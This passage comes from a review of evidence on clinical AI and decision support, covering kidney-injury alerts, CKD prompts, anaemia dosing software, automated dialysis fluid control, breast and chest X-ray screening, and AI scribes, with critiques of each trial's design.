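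Ward teams again often didn't follow the advice. They fully followed 41% of the early recommendations about drugs, fluids and blood pressure support, compared with 68% in the usual care group. But the usual care consultations involved only seven patients, who already had AKI or abnormal blood salts. The difference makes sense. Earlier warnings leave more time to act, but a physician has less reason to stop a useful antibiotic when the patient's creatinine is normal and about five in six patients with the same warning won't develop moderate or severe AKI.

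Churpek and colleagues argue that the result isn't a failure of the risk score, and they are right that the trial didn't compare using the score with not using it. The score selected the patients in both groups, so the trial tested whether an early visit from a nephrologist helps those patients.

### Prompts for chronic kidney disease

Chronic kidney disease develops over years, so a prompt has more time to work. In *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, Zheng, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied 3,390 patients at 30 primary care centres in Beijing and randomly assigned 15 of the centres to use decision-support software. Nephrologists trained the physicians at all 30 centres to manage the disease.

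The software interrupted physicians with pop-ups about undiagnosed CKD, unsuitable drugs and severe complications. They had to click to see its advice on starting kidney-protecting drugs. The researchers compared care before the trial with care six months later.

| Share of patients | Software and training | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| CKD diagnosis recorded | 59.8% → 81.2% | 48.6% → 76.5% |
| Taking a renin-angiotensin blocker | 46.0% → 61.3% | 44.2% → 59.7% |
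| Taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, a newer kidney-protecting drug | 15.2% → 24.3% | 13.8% → 22.1% |
| Blood pressure under control | 49.9% → 49.0% | 45.9% → 48.6% |

Recorded diagnoses rose by 21.4 percentage points with the software and 27.9 without it. The software group had less room to improve because it started with fewer undiagnosed patients. In both groups, the share of patients without a recorded diagnosis fell by slightly more than half, so the smaller rise does not show that the software made diagnosis worse.

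The confidence interval for the difference in percentage points (−10.7 to −2.0) excludes zero, but its width matches a calculation that treats every patient as independent. Patients at the same centre share physicians and habits, and the analysis that allowed for this gave an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.14), which isn't statistically significant.

Nephrologists had just trained the physicians in both groups, so the trial measured what the software added to that training. The software added little or nothing to diagnosis or the use of protective drugs. It might help more where physicians have had no training, or a year after training, when they have forgotten some of it.

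Zheng and colleagues think the training explains most of the improvement. This is plausible, because care improved faster than it had between 2018 and 2022. But every centre received training, so the trial can't prove it.

Physicians clicked on the optional advice only 735 times in six months. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier six-month trial of a tool for predicting kidney failure, in which 57 physicians clicked just 122 times.

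The pop-ups about unsuitable drugs may have done better. Among patients with reduced kidney function, 5.2% in the software group took anti-inflammatory painkillers, compared with 8.3% in the other group. Zheng and colleagues credit the alerts, but they don't report how many patients took these drugs before the trial, so the groups may already have differed.

The researchers had planned to compare hospital admissions over three years, but after these results they decided not to continue the trial as designed. It provides no evidence about whether the software prevents kidney failure or heart disease. However, prompts can sometimes affect patients' health. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an earlier trial by the same researchers was the first in CKD in which decision support significantly improved blood pressure, after many others had failed.

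### Ignored advice or ineffective treatment

These disappointing results could mean that physicians ignored good advice, or that following it would not have helped much. Only the first explanation would favour autonomy, because software that acts alone doesn't depend on physicians following its advice.

Plenty of evidence shows that physicians often don't follow the advice. A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts that they stop paying attention. Healio reports that Abinet Aklilu, who led the trial of specialist recommendations, said at a press briefing that this might be one reason earlier alerts had failed. But in the drug alert trial, the alert worked about as well on prescribers who had seen many of these alerts as on those who had seen few. Fatigue from the other alerts in the record may still have weakened its effect from the start.

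Physicians also have reasons for not acting. Those in Beijing told the researchers that protective drugs have no visible short-term benefit, and that they worried the drugs might cause low blood pressure or worsen kidney function. Software that prescribed the drugs automatically would remove the hesitation but not the risks.

Low uptake also makes it hard to tell whether the treatments work. Suppose stopping a drug halves a patient's risk of a bad outcome, from 25% to 12.5%. The drug alert led to about five more patients in 100 stopping a drug, so it would reduce bad outcomes by only about 0.6 percentage points. Wilson and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall of 3.6 points, so they would probably have missed the benefit of even a treatment this effective. If software had stopped the drugs for everyone, bad outcomes would have fallen by about 5.5 points.

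The best evidence for the first explanation comes from BigpAK-2, an international trial that Churpek and colleagues describe. It included 1,180 patients who had just had surgery and whose urine tests showed a high risk of AKI. Staff carried out a full care bundle for 47% of one group and 5% of the other. Moderate or severe AKI developed in 14.4% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. Preventive care can therefore work, at least in these patients, if staff provide it.

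But much of that care happens at the bedside. *Implementation of the kidney protection strategy in critically ill patients* describes a similar set of measures, including monitoring the circulation, keeping blood pressure high enough and avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. Five European centres delivered the full set to only 31% of their patients, and blood pressure was the measure they achieved least often. In very sick patients, this may be because blood pressure stays low despite treatment. Software could not do most of this work even if it were allowed to act without a physician's approval.

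Cancelling a prescription would be the easiest action for autonomous software to take, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Physicians already stop most anti-inflammatory painkillers, experts disagree about stopping renin-angiotensin blockers, and stopping proton pump inhibitors seems to explain little of the benefit in patients who took them. Pharmacy Times (2026) quotes Jay Koyner, who worked on the Chicago trial, as saying that researchers still need to find out which drug changes help patients at risk of AKI "without causing other harms".

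For patients who already have AKI, the second explanation therefore seems at least as plausible as the first. A trial that randomly assigned patients to stop or continue a particular drug would be more informative than another trial of alerts. Until such a trial is done, automation could make matters worse, because if stopping a drug harms some patients, software that always stops it will harm more of them than an alert that physicians often ignore.

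## Dose advice and automatic control in dialysis

Dialysis suits software better than a hospital ward does. Most people on haemodialysis have three sessions a week, and the machine records its settings and measurements each time. Regular blood tests show how the last dose worked. Tangri and colleagues consider dialysis a prime candidate for AI because it is highly standardised and produces a lot of data on each patient.

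Dialysis software varies widely in how much control it leaves to clinicians. The Anemia Control Model recommends drug doses, which a nephrologist accepts or rejects. Some dialysis machines automatically change the rate of fluid removal during a session. DaVita, a large US dialysis company, has a model that flags patients who are likely to stop home dialysis, and its nurses decide how to respond.

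### Why haemoglobin overshoots

The kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Failing kidneys release too little of it, so most people on dialysis become anaemic, meaning they have too little haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Physicians treat them with iron and erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), drugs that act like erythropoietin.

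Physicians choose a dose to keep haemoglobin within a narrow range, often 10–12 grams per decilitre (g/dL). Low haemoglobin causes fatigue, while trials that aimed for high haemoglobin found more strokes and blood clots. In *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (2024), Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues cite findings that only 45–65% of haemodialysis patients consistently stay within the target range.

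One reason is the delay between a dose and its effect. An ESA increases the production of new red cells but has no effect on those already in the blood. The new cells take days to appear and then survive for months, so haemoglobin today depends on the doses of the past few months.

A simplified example shows why this leads to overshooting. Suppose every red cell lives exactly three months, so haemoglobin is the sum of the last three months' production. A patient who produces 3.0 g/dL a month has a haemoglobin of 9.0. His physician raises the dose, which increases production to 3.6. A month later his haemoglobin is still below 10, so she raises the dose again.

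| Month | Production after two increases | Haemoglobin after two increases | Haemoglobin after one increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 10.8 |

The first increase was enough, but it needed three months to take full effect. The second raised the patient's haemoglobin above 12, so the physician returned to the original dose, and by month six his haemoglobin had fallen back to its starting level. Each of her decisions looked reasonable given the latest blood test. Software that predicts the effect of doses already given could avoid this mistake.

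### How the Anemia Control Model chooses a dose

Fresenius Medical Care, which makes dialysis equipment and runs clinics, developed the Anemia Control Model and uses it in them. Cheungpasitporn and colleagues report that more than 100 centres have used the model since 2013. It is certified in Europe as a medical device, and the company says it is in use outside the United States.

Garbelli and colleagues explain how the software works. Once a month, a neural network uses the patient's haemoglobin results from the past 120 days, recent ESA and iron doses, and other measurements such as signs of inflammation to predict how haemoglobin would change under different doses. A second component scores each dose, favouring those that are likely to bring haemoglobin to the target and that use less of the drug. The software recommends the dose with the highest score.

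The nephrologist sees the recommendation in the clinic's computer system and accepts or rejects it, so the model works at A1 or A2, depending on whether accepting also creates the order. The software makes no recommendation if the dose records contain errors, or if the patient has recently missed many treatments or has porphyria, a rare disorder of haemoglobin production.

The scoring also involves a medical judgment, because someone had to choose the target and decide how to weigh a lower dose against a better chance of reaching it. A nephrologist who sees only the recommended dose might not notice if she would have made that trade-off differently.

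### What the observational studies found

The best-known early study is *An international observational study suggests that artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2016), by Barbieri and colleagues. It compared a year of ordinary care with a year of using the model, for 752 patients at three clinics in different countries. The share of haemoglobin results on target rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, and haemoglobin fluctuated less. The median dose of darbepoetin, an ESA, fell from 0.63 to 0.46 micrograms per kilogram a month.

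These improvements are useful, but no group in the study continued with ordinary care through the second year, so a change in staff or in how the clinics gave iron could have caused part of the difference.

When physicians followed the model's advice, 83.2% of results were on target, compared with 76.6% overall. This gap could arise even if following the advice had no effect, because physicians may reject it mainly for patients whose haemoglobin is hard to control, such as those who are bleeding or have an infection. Suppose four-fifths of results come from stable patients and are on target 83.2% of the time, while the rest come from unstable patients and are on target 50% of the time, whether or not physicians follow the advice. If physicians follow it for all the stable patients and none of the unstable ones, 83.2% of results will be on target when they follow it and 76.6% overall, which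 matches the published figures.

Garbelli and colleagues studied hospital admissions and deaths, which matter more to patients, using the records of people who began treatment at Fresenius clinics in ten European countries between 2014 and 2019. After matching, they compared about 1,950 patients treated according to the model's advice with the same number at clinics that had never switched the model on. Over a year, the first group had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patients and the second had 86.7, a difference of about one admission for every eight patients. Deaths didn't differ significantly (hazard ratio 0.93, P=0.51).

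The study counted patients as treated according to the model's advice only if their physicians had accepted more than 65% of the recommendations. This threshold is not the model's overall acceptance rate. It creates the same problem as before, because if physicians tend to reject advice for sicker patients, the study removes some of the sickest patients from one side of the comparison.

Garbelli and colleagues tried to correct for this. They estimated from each patient's characteristics how likely physicians would be to keep accepting the advice, then paired patients with similar estimates. This was a sensible precaution, but the paired groups still differed considerably:

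| | Model's advice followed | Clinics without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Connected to the machine through a fistula | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Average Kt/V, a measure of how thoroughly dialysis cleans the blood | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Treated with haemodiafiltration | 74.6% | 19.5% |

The age difference should have made the model look worse, since older people tend to be admitted to hospital more often. The other differences probably favoured it. A fistula, a surgical join between an artery and a vein, causes fewer acute complications than a catheter. Some studies have found that haemodiafiltration, a form of haemodialysis that also removes larger waste molecules, reduces hospital admissions, although several trials have not.

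Admissions were still 12% lower with the model after adjustment for Kt/V. But Garbelli and colleagues couldn't adjust for haemodiafiltration, because the clinics that used the model were largely the ones that offered this treatment. Average haemoglobin was nearly the same in the two groups (11.3 and 11.2 g/dL), so any benefit from the model would have to come mainly from steadier haemoglobin or lower doses. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model reduces hospital admissions.

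All of its authors work for Fresenius. One of them, Len Usvyat, also belongs to the American Society of Nephrology workgroup whose paper credits the model with better patient outcomes, so that endorsement is not fully independent of the company.

### Randomised trials of dose advice

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Vifor Fresenius Medical Care Renal Pharma began one, *Artificial Intelligence for Optimal Anemia Management in End-stage Renal Disease*, but it stopped because standard practice at the site "caused unforeseen issues" for using the model, according to its registry entry. The useful randomised evidence comes from other software.

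*Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability* (Fuertinger, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that simulates different doses for each patient and recommends one every two weeks. The program uses equations for how the body makes and loses red cells, and fits them to each patient by estimating quantities such as how long that patient's red cells live. It isn't trained AI in the usual sense. The trial enrolled 96 patients with fluctuating haemoglobin at five US Fresenius clinics. Half received the doses the program recommended, and half received doses set by the clinics' usual written protocol. The haemoglobin target was 10–11 g/dL in both groups.

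| Outcome over 26 weeks | Program | Usual protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of haemoglobin results on target | 47% | 38% |
| Patients with fluctuating haemoglobin | 45% | 82% |
| Median ESA dose (micrograms per 30 days) | 69 | 91 |

The difference in the share of results on target was statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the median difference, 3 to 16 percentage points). The difference in ESA dose was significant only after allowing for patients' weight. The trial was too small to measure effects on strokes, admissions or deaths. It is good evidence that personal dosing can steady haemoglobin in patients whose levels are hard to control, and this doesn't seem to require a neural network.

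Clinicians overrode 31 of the program's 561 recommendations, or 5.5%. This could mean that the recommendations were nearly always sensible or that clinicians rarely questioned them. The trial included no deliberately wrong doses, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

Computer advice hasn't always made haemoglobin steadier. UK Kidney History's *Decision Support in renal anaemia 1998-2019* describes a British system that recommended ESA and iron doses based on laboratory results. The spread of haemoglobin values among patients didn't change significantly when clinics used it.

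The closest comparison of AI with physicians was at a hospital in Taiwan. In *Computer-assisted prescription of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis*, Lim, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 124 patients to doses chosen by AI or by nephrologists. A second physician, who didn't know whether the AI or a nephrologist had chosen each dose, reviewed every prescription and replaced any that risked taking haemoglobin below 9 or above 13 g/dL. This physician replaced 11 of the AI's doses and 5 of the nephrologists', a difference that could be due to chance.

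Lim and colleagues tested four AI models in turn, each for six or seven weeks. Haemoglobin was between 10 and 12 g/dL for 69.7% of the AI group and 73.5% of the nephrologists' group. The trial's standard for being no worse than the nephrologists allowed the haemoglobin of a model's patients to be, on average, up to 0.25 g/dL further from the target of 11 g/dL. Only the first and simplest model met this standard.

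All four models had earlier predicted haemoglobin to within an average of 0.5 g/dL on past records, but accurate prediction didn't guarantee good dosing. The models tended to prescribe either no drug or the maximum dose. In the last test, 96% of the AI's prescriptions were at one of these extremes, compared with 52% of the nephrologists'. Lim and colleagues explain that the models were designed to reach a haemoglobin of 11, but nothing in them favoured gradual dose changes.

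The order of testing makes the comparison between models unreliable. Lim and colleagues assumed that doses from one test didn't affect the next, but red cells live longer than the few weeks for which each model ran. The first model started with patients whose haemoglobin reflected months of physicians' dosing, while each later model started with patients still affected by the previous model's doses. This advantage may partly explain the first model's success. The trial shows that AI dosing with a physician checking for dangerous doses is feasible over a few months, but it is weak evidence about which model is best or how any of them would perform over a year.

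### Machines that adjust fluid removal

People whose kidneys have failed pass little or no urine, so water builds up between sessions and the dialysis machine has to remove it. The machine takes water from the blood, and water from the surrounding tissues replaces it. If the machine removes water faster than the tissues can replace it, blood volume falls and blood pressure may drop suddenly. Patients can get cramps or faint.

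The physician prescribes a target weight, the patient's estimated weight without excess fluid. A man who arrives 3 kilograms above it needs to lose about 3 litres of fluid. An ordinary machine would remove 750 millilitres an hour over a four-hour session unless a nurse changed the rate.

Some machines adjust the rate themselves, using a sensor that tracks how concentrated the blood is. Dialysis removes water but leaves the red cells, so the share of the blood made up of red cells, called the haematocrit, rises as the volume falls. If no red cells enter or leave the circulation,

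blood volume as a share of its starting value = starting haematocrit ÷ current haematocrit

If the haematocrit rises from 30% to 33.3%, the blood volume has fallen to about 90% of its starting value. The machine compares this figure with the planned course for the session. It slows fluid removal if the volume is falling too fast and speeds it up if the volume is falling more slowly than planned. It repeats this process until the session ends. Some systems also adjust the amount of salt in the dialysis fluid, which affects how quickly water moves out of the tissues.

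This is bounded delegated action (A3) because nobody approves each change. Clinicians set the limits beforehand, such as the total amount of fluid, the fastest permitted rate and the lowest acceptable blood volume. The insulin software in the Stanford trial also worked within a clinician's settings, but it changed doses over days rather than within a session.

Sometimes the machine can't satisfy all the limits. Suppose it removes 1.5 litres from this man in the first two hours, then has to slow down and removes only 0.4 litres in the third. It would need to remove 1.1 litres in the last hour, but his physician has set a maximum rate of 0.9 litres an hour. An alarm alerts the nurse that the session will end 0.2 litres short. She can extend it by about 13 minutes, or leave the extra fluid for the next session. The choice may depend on whether he is short of breath, or whether his transport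 home is waiting.

Many of these machines use conventional control algorithms, which are fixed equations written by engineers, rather than AI trained on data. Their record therefore can't show whether a trained model would be safe in the same role.

A machine that keeps blood volume on its planned course is useful only if patients have fewer drops in blood pressure, feel better or spend less time in hospital. The benefit also depends on the target weight being right. If a patient loses muscle and gains the same weight in fluid, his old target is now too high, and a machine that reaches it exactly will leave him with too much fluid after every session.

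AI trained on past treatment might help to set that target weight. Madami and colleagues describe such a model, but researchers have tested it only on old records and in simulations.

Other models warn staff that blood pressure is about to fall, and Cheungpasitporn and colleagues report that some can do so up to an hour ahead. They also report that several centres have tried displays that show the risk and suggest preventive steps, and that these displays have contributed to fewer episodes of low blood pressure. Madami and colleagues are more cautious about one leading model. Its developers trained it on 261,647 dialysis sessions, but nobody has tested it prospectively or on data from elsewhere. Nurses who receive a warning still decide whether to slow fluid removal, so these models leave them more control than the automatic machines do.

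### Patients who may stop home dialysis

In peritoneal dialysis, patients fill the abdomen with fluid that draws waste and water out of the blood, then drain it. They usually do this every day at home. Some stop because of infections, and others because they or their families are exhausted. DaVita's model flags patients who seem likely to stop, and nurses decide whether and how to respond, for example by phoning, repeating the training or arranging a visit.

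People still make the clinical decision, but the model influences which patients get their attention. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients would stop within three months. The model flags 100 patients, including 24 of those 40. Nurses then call 76 patients who weren't about to stop, which takes time but does little harm. The 16 patients the model missed may get less attention than before if nurses rely on the list.

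A company's figures on such a programme need a comparison group. In this example, 76% of the flagged patients would continue even if nobody called them, so a company could truthfully report that three-quarters of the patients its nurses called stayed on home dialysis, even if the calls achieved nothing. A fair test would randomly assign some of the flagged patients to the extra calls and the rest to ordinary care.

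Staying on home dialysis isn't always the best result. A woman worn out by treating herself every night may be better off at a clinic, but a model that predicts which patients will stop classifies her decision as a failure that should be prevented. A nurse who knows her can help her leave home dialysis safely.

Adam Weinstein, DaVita's chief medical information officer, argues for this division of work. In a DaVita press release (2026), he says that health systems should keep AI "advisory rather than determinative", and that patients sometimes stick to a treatment because they trust the person in front of them. This is a company's description of good practice and doesn't show how its clinics use their software.

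Models can also help to choose the type of dialysis. Cheungpasitporn and colleagues describe a model built from the records of nearly 200,000 US patients, which distinguished those on home dialysis from those treated in clinics fairly well (area under the curve 0.80). A simulation suggested that the share of patients dialysing at home could rise from 17.3% to about 28% if the best regional practices spread nationally. This projection doesn't measure what would happen if nephrologists used the model.

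### Which decisions stay with the nephrologist

| | Anemia Control Model | Automatic fluid removal | Home dialysis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's role | Recommends a monthly dose | Changes the removal rate during the session | Flags patients at risk of stopping |
| Target | Haemoglobin range, set beforehand | Weight, set by the physician | Agreed with the patient |
| Limits | Physician can reject any dose | Set by clinicians before the session | Software changes no treatment |
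| Individual action | Nephrologist accepts or rejects each dose | Machine acts; staff respond to alarms | Nurses choose, and involve the nephrologist if treatment may change |

Part of the difference comes from how often each decision arises. A nephrologist can review an ESA dose once a month, but nobody could approve a new fluid removal rate every few minutes for a room full of patients. A nurse may also see within minutes that a patient is losing fluid too quickly, whereas the full effect of a wrong ESA dose takes months to appear.

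A clinic could still delegate some ESA dosing by letting software make small changes and sending larger ones to the nephrologist. This would have caught many of the extreme doses in the Taiwanese trial. It might not prevent overshooting, though, because several small increases can add up to a large one before the first has taken full effect. The software would therefore need a limit on the total change over several months as well as on each change.

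## Effects on workload and time

Hospitals often hope that AI will save specialists' time, but saving time can mean several things. Suppose software sorts the blood results in a kidney clinic. The nephrologist might spend less time on each result, or the same time on fewer results. She might work the same hours but find them less tiring. Or she might finish early only because a nurse now calls the flagged patients.

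Studies of workload need to separate time per case, the number of cases a physician must review, mental effort, and work shifted to other people or later stages of care. A tool can improve one of these without improving the others. In REFINe, GPT-5's suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses but did not change how long the physicians took.

### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce specialists' workload while leaving the decision to them comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second radiologist, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

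Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read the scan.

| Risk score | Radiologists | What the software showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
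| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. They could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

A radiologist made every decision about recall. Radiologists were instructed to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. But the software decided how many radiologists would look at each scan without anyone's approval. On Liu and Liu's scale, the software operated at A1 when giving advice about cancer and at A3 when allocating radiologists' work.

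| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The increase in recalls wasn't statistically significant.

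Nearly all the saving came from removing second readings. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the 3,800 scans that scored 10 and another 368 that the software gave no score. The AI group therefore had about 4,200 second readings, compared with nearly 53,000 in the other group. Adding two readings for each consensus meeting gives totals within 40 of the published figures for both groups.

Hernström and colleagues measured workload by counting readings and meetings, not by timing them, so the trial doesn't show that AI made any reading faster. Some readings may have taken longer, because radiologists had to look again after turning on the AI's marks. But the average reading would have had to take 79% longer to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

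A screening programme can save work this way only if it uses two readers. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. The results come from a single Swedish programme with low recall rates, which used one make of mammography machine and one AI product.

### Cancers found between screenings

Fewer readings would not be worthwhile if radiologists missed more cancers. MASAI tested this mainly by counting interval cancers, which physicians diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers.

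The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that limit. This is good evidence that removing most second readings did not make screening much worse, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain reported that AI "achieved a 12% reduction", whereas the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

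AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining additional cancers may have been found at the next screening anyway, while others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). This distinction affects workload because earlier detection brings treatment forward, whereas overdiagnosis leads to treatment the woman didn't need.

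The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were invasive and AI did not increase detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. It did increase detection of in situ cancers overall, from 45 to 68. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women at the next screening.

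### When later stages get busier

A British study of AI in breast screening suggests that fewer readings can come with more work later. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that, on past scans, AI reduced the number of readings from 288,616 to 195,983. This is a 32.1% reduction in the number of readings, though the article calls it a reduction in reading time.

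The researchers also tested the software on 9,266 current cases in London. Its recall rate was above the target at first and stayed higher after they adjusted the study's criteria. Another part of the study, in 50,000 women, used AI for arbitration, which settles disagreements between readers. More cases needed arbitration, but the overall workload fell.

In London, AI completed a reading in an average of 17.7 minutes, compared with 2.08 days for the first human reader. A mammogram spends most of those two days waiting for a radiologist to read it. Faster results may be valuable to women, but these figures don't measure how much work the software saved.

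Adding AI as an extra reader can't reduce the number of readings radiologists do. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan and the AI acted as a third reader. The AI could send a scan to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This may find more cancers, but it also adds discussions.

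### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, whereas Oxipit's ChestLink software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, which removes their only human reading.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains why autonomous reporting appeals to hospitals in the United Kingdom. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The ChestLink software has a European safety certificate, the CE mark, for autonomous reporting. But British hospitals can't legally use software this way, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report.

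The miss rate depends on how cautiously the hospital sets the software. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which the software's sensitivity was above 99%, but at that setting its specificity was only 28–67%, so it sent many normal X-rays to a radiologist. A Danish study of 1,961 patients at four hospitals, described by RSNA, looked for a better balance. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that the software had a critical miss rate of over 1% at a sensitivity of 95.4%, and that in many cases it made fewer critical misses than physicians.

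Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are normal, and its AI software has a sensitivity of 99%. A radiologist needs one minute for a normal X-ray and three for an abnormal one, so reading them all would take 1,800 minutes.

| Specificity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of X-rays removed | Share of reading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 168 | 4 | 17% | 10% |
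| 67% | 402 | 4 | 41% | 23% |

When AI removes normal X-rays from radiologists' worklists, the share of reading time saved is much smaller than the share of X-rays removed, because normal X-rays are quicker to read. A hospital that planned its staffing from the number of X-rays removed would end up with too few radiologists.

The remaining X-rays would also be harder on average. Nash and colleagues warn that a list of mostly subtle or complex cases could tire radiologists and lead to more errors. Radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays may also become less confident about calling one normal, and trainees would have fewer to learn from. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, leaving some normal X-rays on radiologists' lists, and having radiologists check a random sample of those the software has cleared. These precautions are sensible, but the last two would use up some of the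 time saved.

Patients may not want autonomous AI even if it saves time. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

### Notes drafted by AI

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study in which physicians spent 49.2% of the office day on electronic records and desk work, and only 27% face to face with patients. AI scribes are meant to reduce this workload by recording the conversation during a visit and drafting a note, which the physician corrects and signs.

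The American Society of Nephrology's workgroup was cautious about AI scribes. Tangri and colleagues describe the early results as mixed, with scribes reducing clinicians' mental burden but saving "only a few minutes per day".

Gong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 21 studies of clinical AI, with 2,885 health professionals. The studies ranged from randomised trials to before-and-after comparisons of the same clinicians. Clinicians with AI scribes reported less effort, time pressure and exhaustion. Documentation time fell slightly on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

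This is weak evidence that scribes don't save time. The estimate for documentation time combines only two studies, and its confidence interval includes both a large saving and a moderate loss. Gong and colleagues also excluded studies that measured time but not mental workload or burnout, so they left out some of the most relevant evidence.

A simulation helps explain how AI scribes could reduce writing without shortening the physician's workday. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But those using a scribe also had to review and edit its draft, and the visit was not significantly shorter. Some of the time saved on writing may have gone to the patient, which would be a benefit even if the physician's workday were no shorter.

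Time savings may also depend on how much physicians use the scribe. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, savings are most prominent among heavy users, whom most studies define as those who use a scribe for at least 60% or 70% of their notes. Making everyone use a scribe might not save as much time, because physicians who find that it saves them time are more likely to keep using it.

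### Burnout and mental effort

Results for burnout are more encouraging. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 physicians and other practitioners at six US health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. They also spent less time on notes after hours.

However, the study compared clinicians with themselves before they had the scribe, so burnout may have fallen for unrelated reasons. Enthusiasm about a new tool could also explain part of the change over a period as short as a month.

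Gong and colleagues combined three studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with a scribe (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). In a clinic where half of the physicians are burned out, burnout would fall to about 32%. But the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new settings, runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout in that clinic could end up anywhere from 6% to 79%. Gong and colleagues rate their certainty about burnout as low, partly because the participants were early adopters who had volunteered.

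Other kinds of AI don't seem to reduce mental effort as reliably. Gong and colleagues found mixed results or a higher workload with AI for imaging and decision support. In one study, software improved radiologists' reading of prostate scans without reducing their workload. In another, a model that predicted sepsis in children increased perceived workload and contributed to alert fatigue.

Gong and colleagues suggest that physicians carry a "verification burden", the effort of checking the software's output. A scribe replaces a task the physician would otherwise do, while a diagnostic program often adds a second opinion to work she still does herself. This explanation is plausible, but none of the 21 studies measured the burden directly.

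Lower mental effort could also be a bad sign. Gong and colleagues note that readers can accept polished text without examining it critically. A physician who signs drafts without reading them would probably report less effort and save more time than one who checks every dose.

### Drafted replies to patients

Patients send physicians more electronic messages than they did before the pandemic. In April 2023, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, announced a pilot of AI that drafts replies for clinicians to edit and send. Many US health systems have since adopted the tool. Tangri and colleagues conclude that it may reduce mental burden but doesn't necessarily save much time.

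The reason may be that writing is only part of answering a message. If a man on dialysis asks whether he can take a cold remedy, his nephrologist must still read his question and check his medicines.

A bad draft also wastes time. Suppose a physician takes 90 seconds to write a reply herself. With a draft, she spends 30 seconds reading it and, if it is usable, another 30 editing it, which saves her 30 seconds. If it isn't usable, she still has to write her own reply and loses the 30 seconds she spent reading. The tool therefore saves time only if more than half of its drafts are usable.

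### Subtracting checking and follow-up

The same reasoning applies to most software that proposes a decision for a physician to approve. The time saved is the time the task used to take, minus the time the physician spends checking the software's answers and the time any additional follow-up takes.

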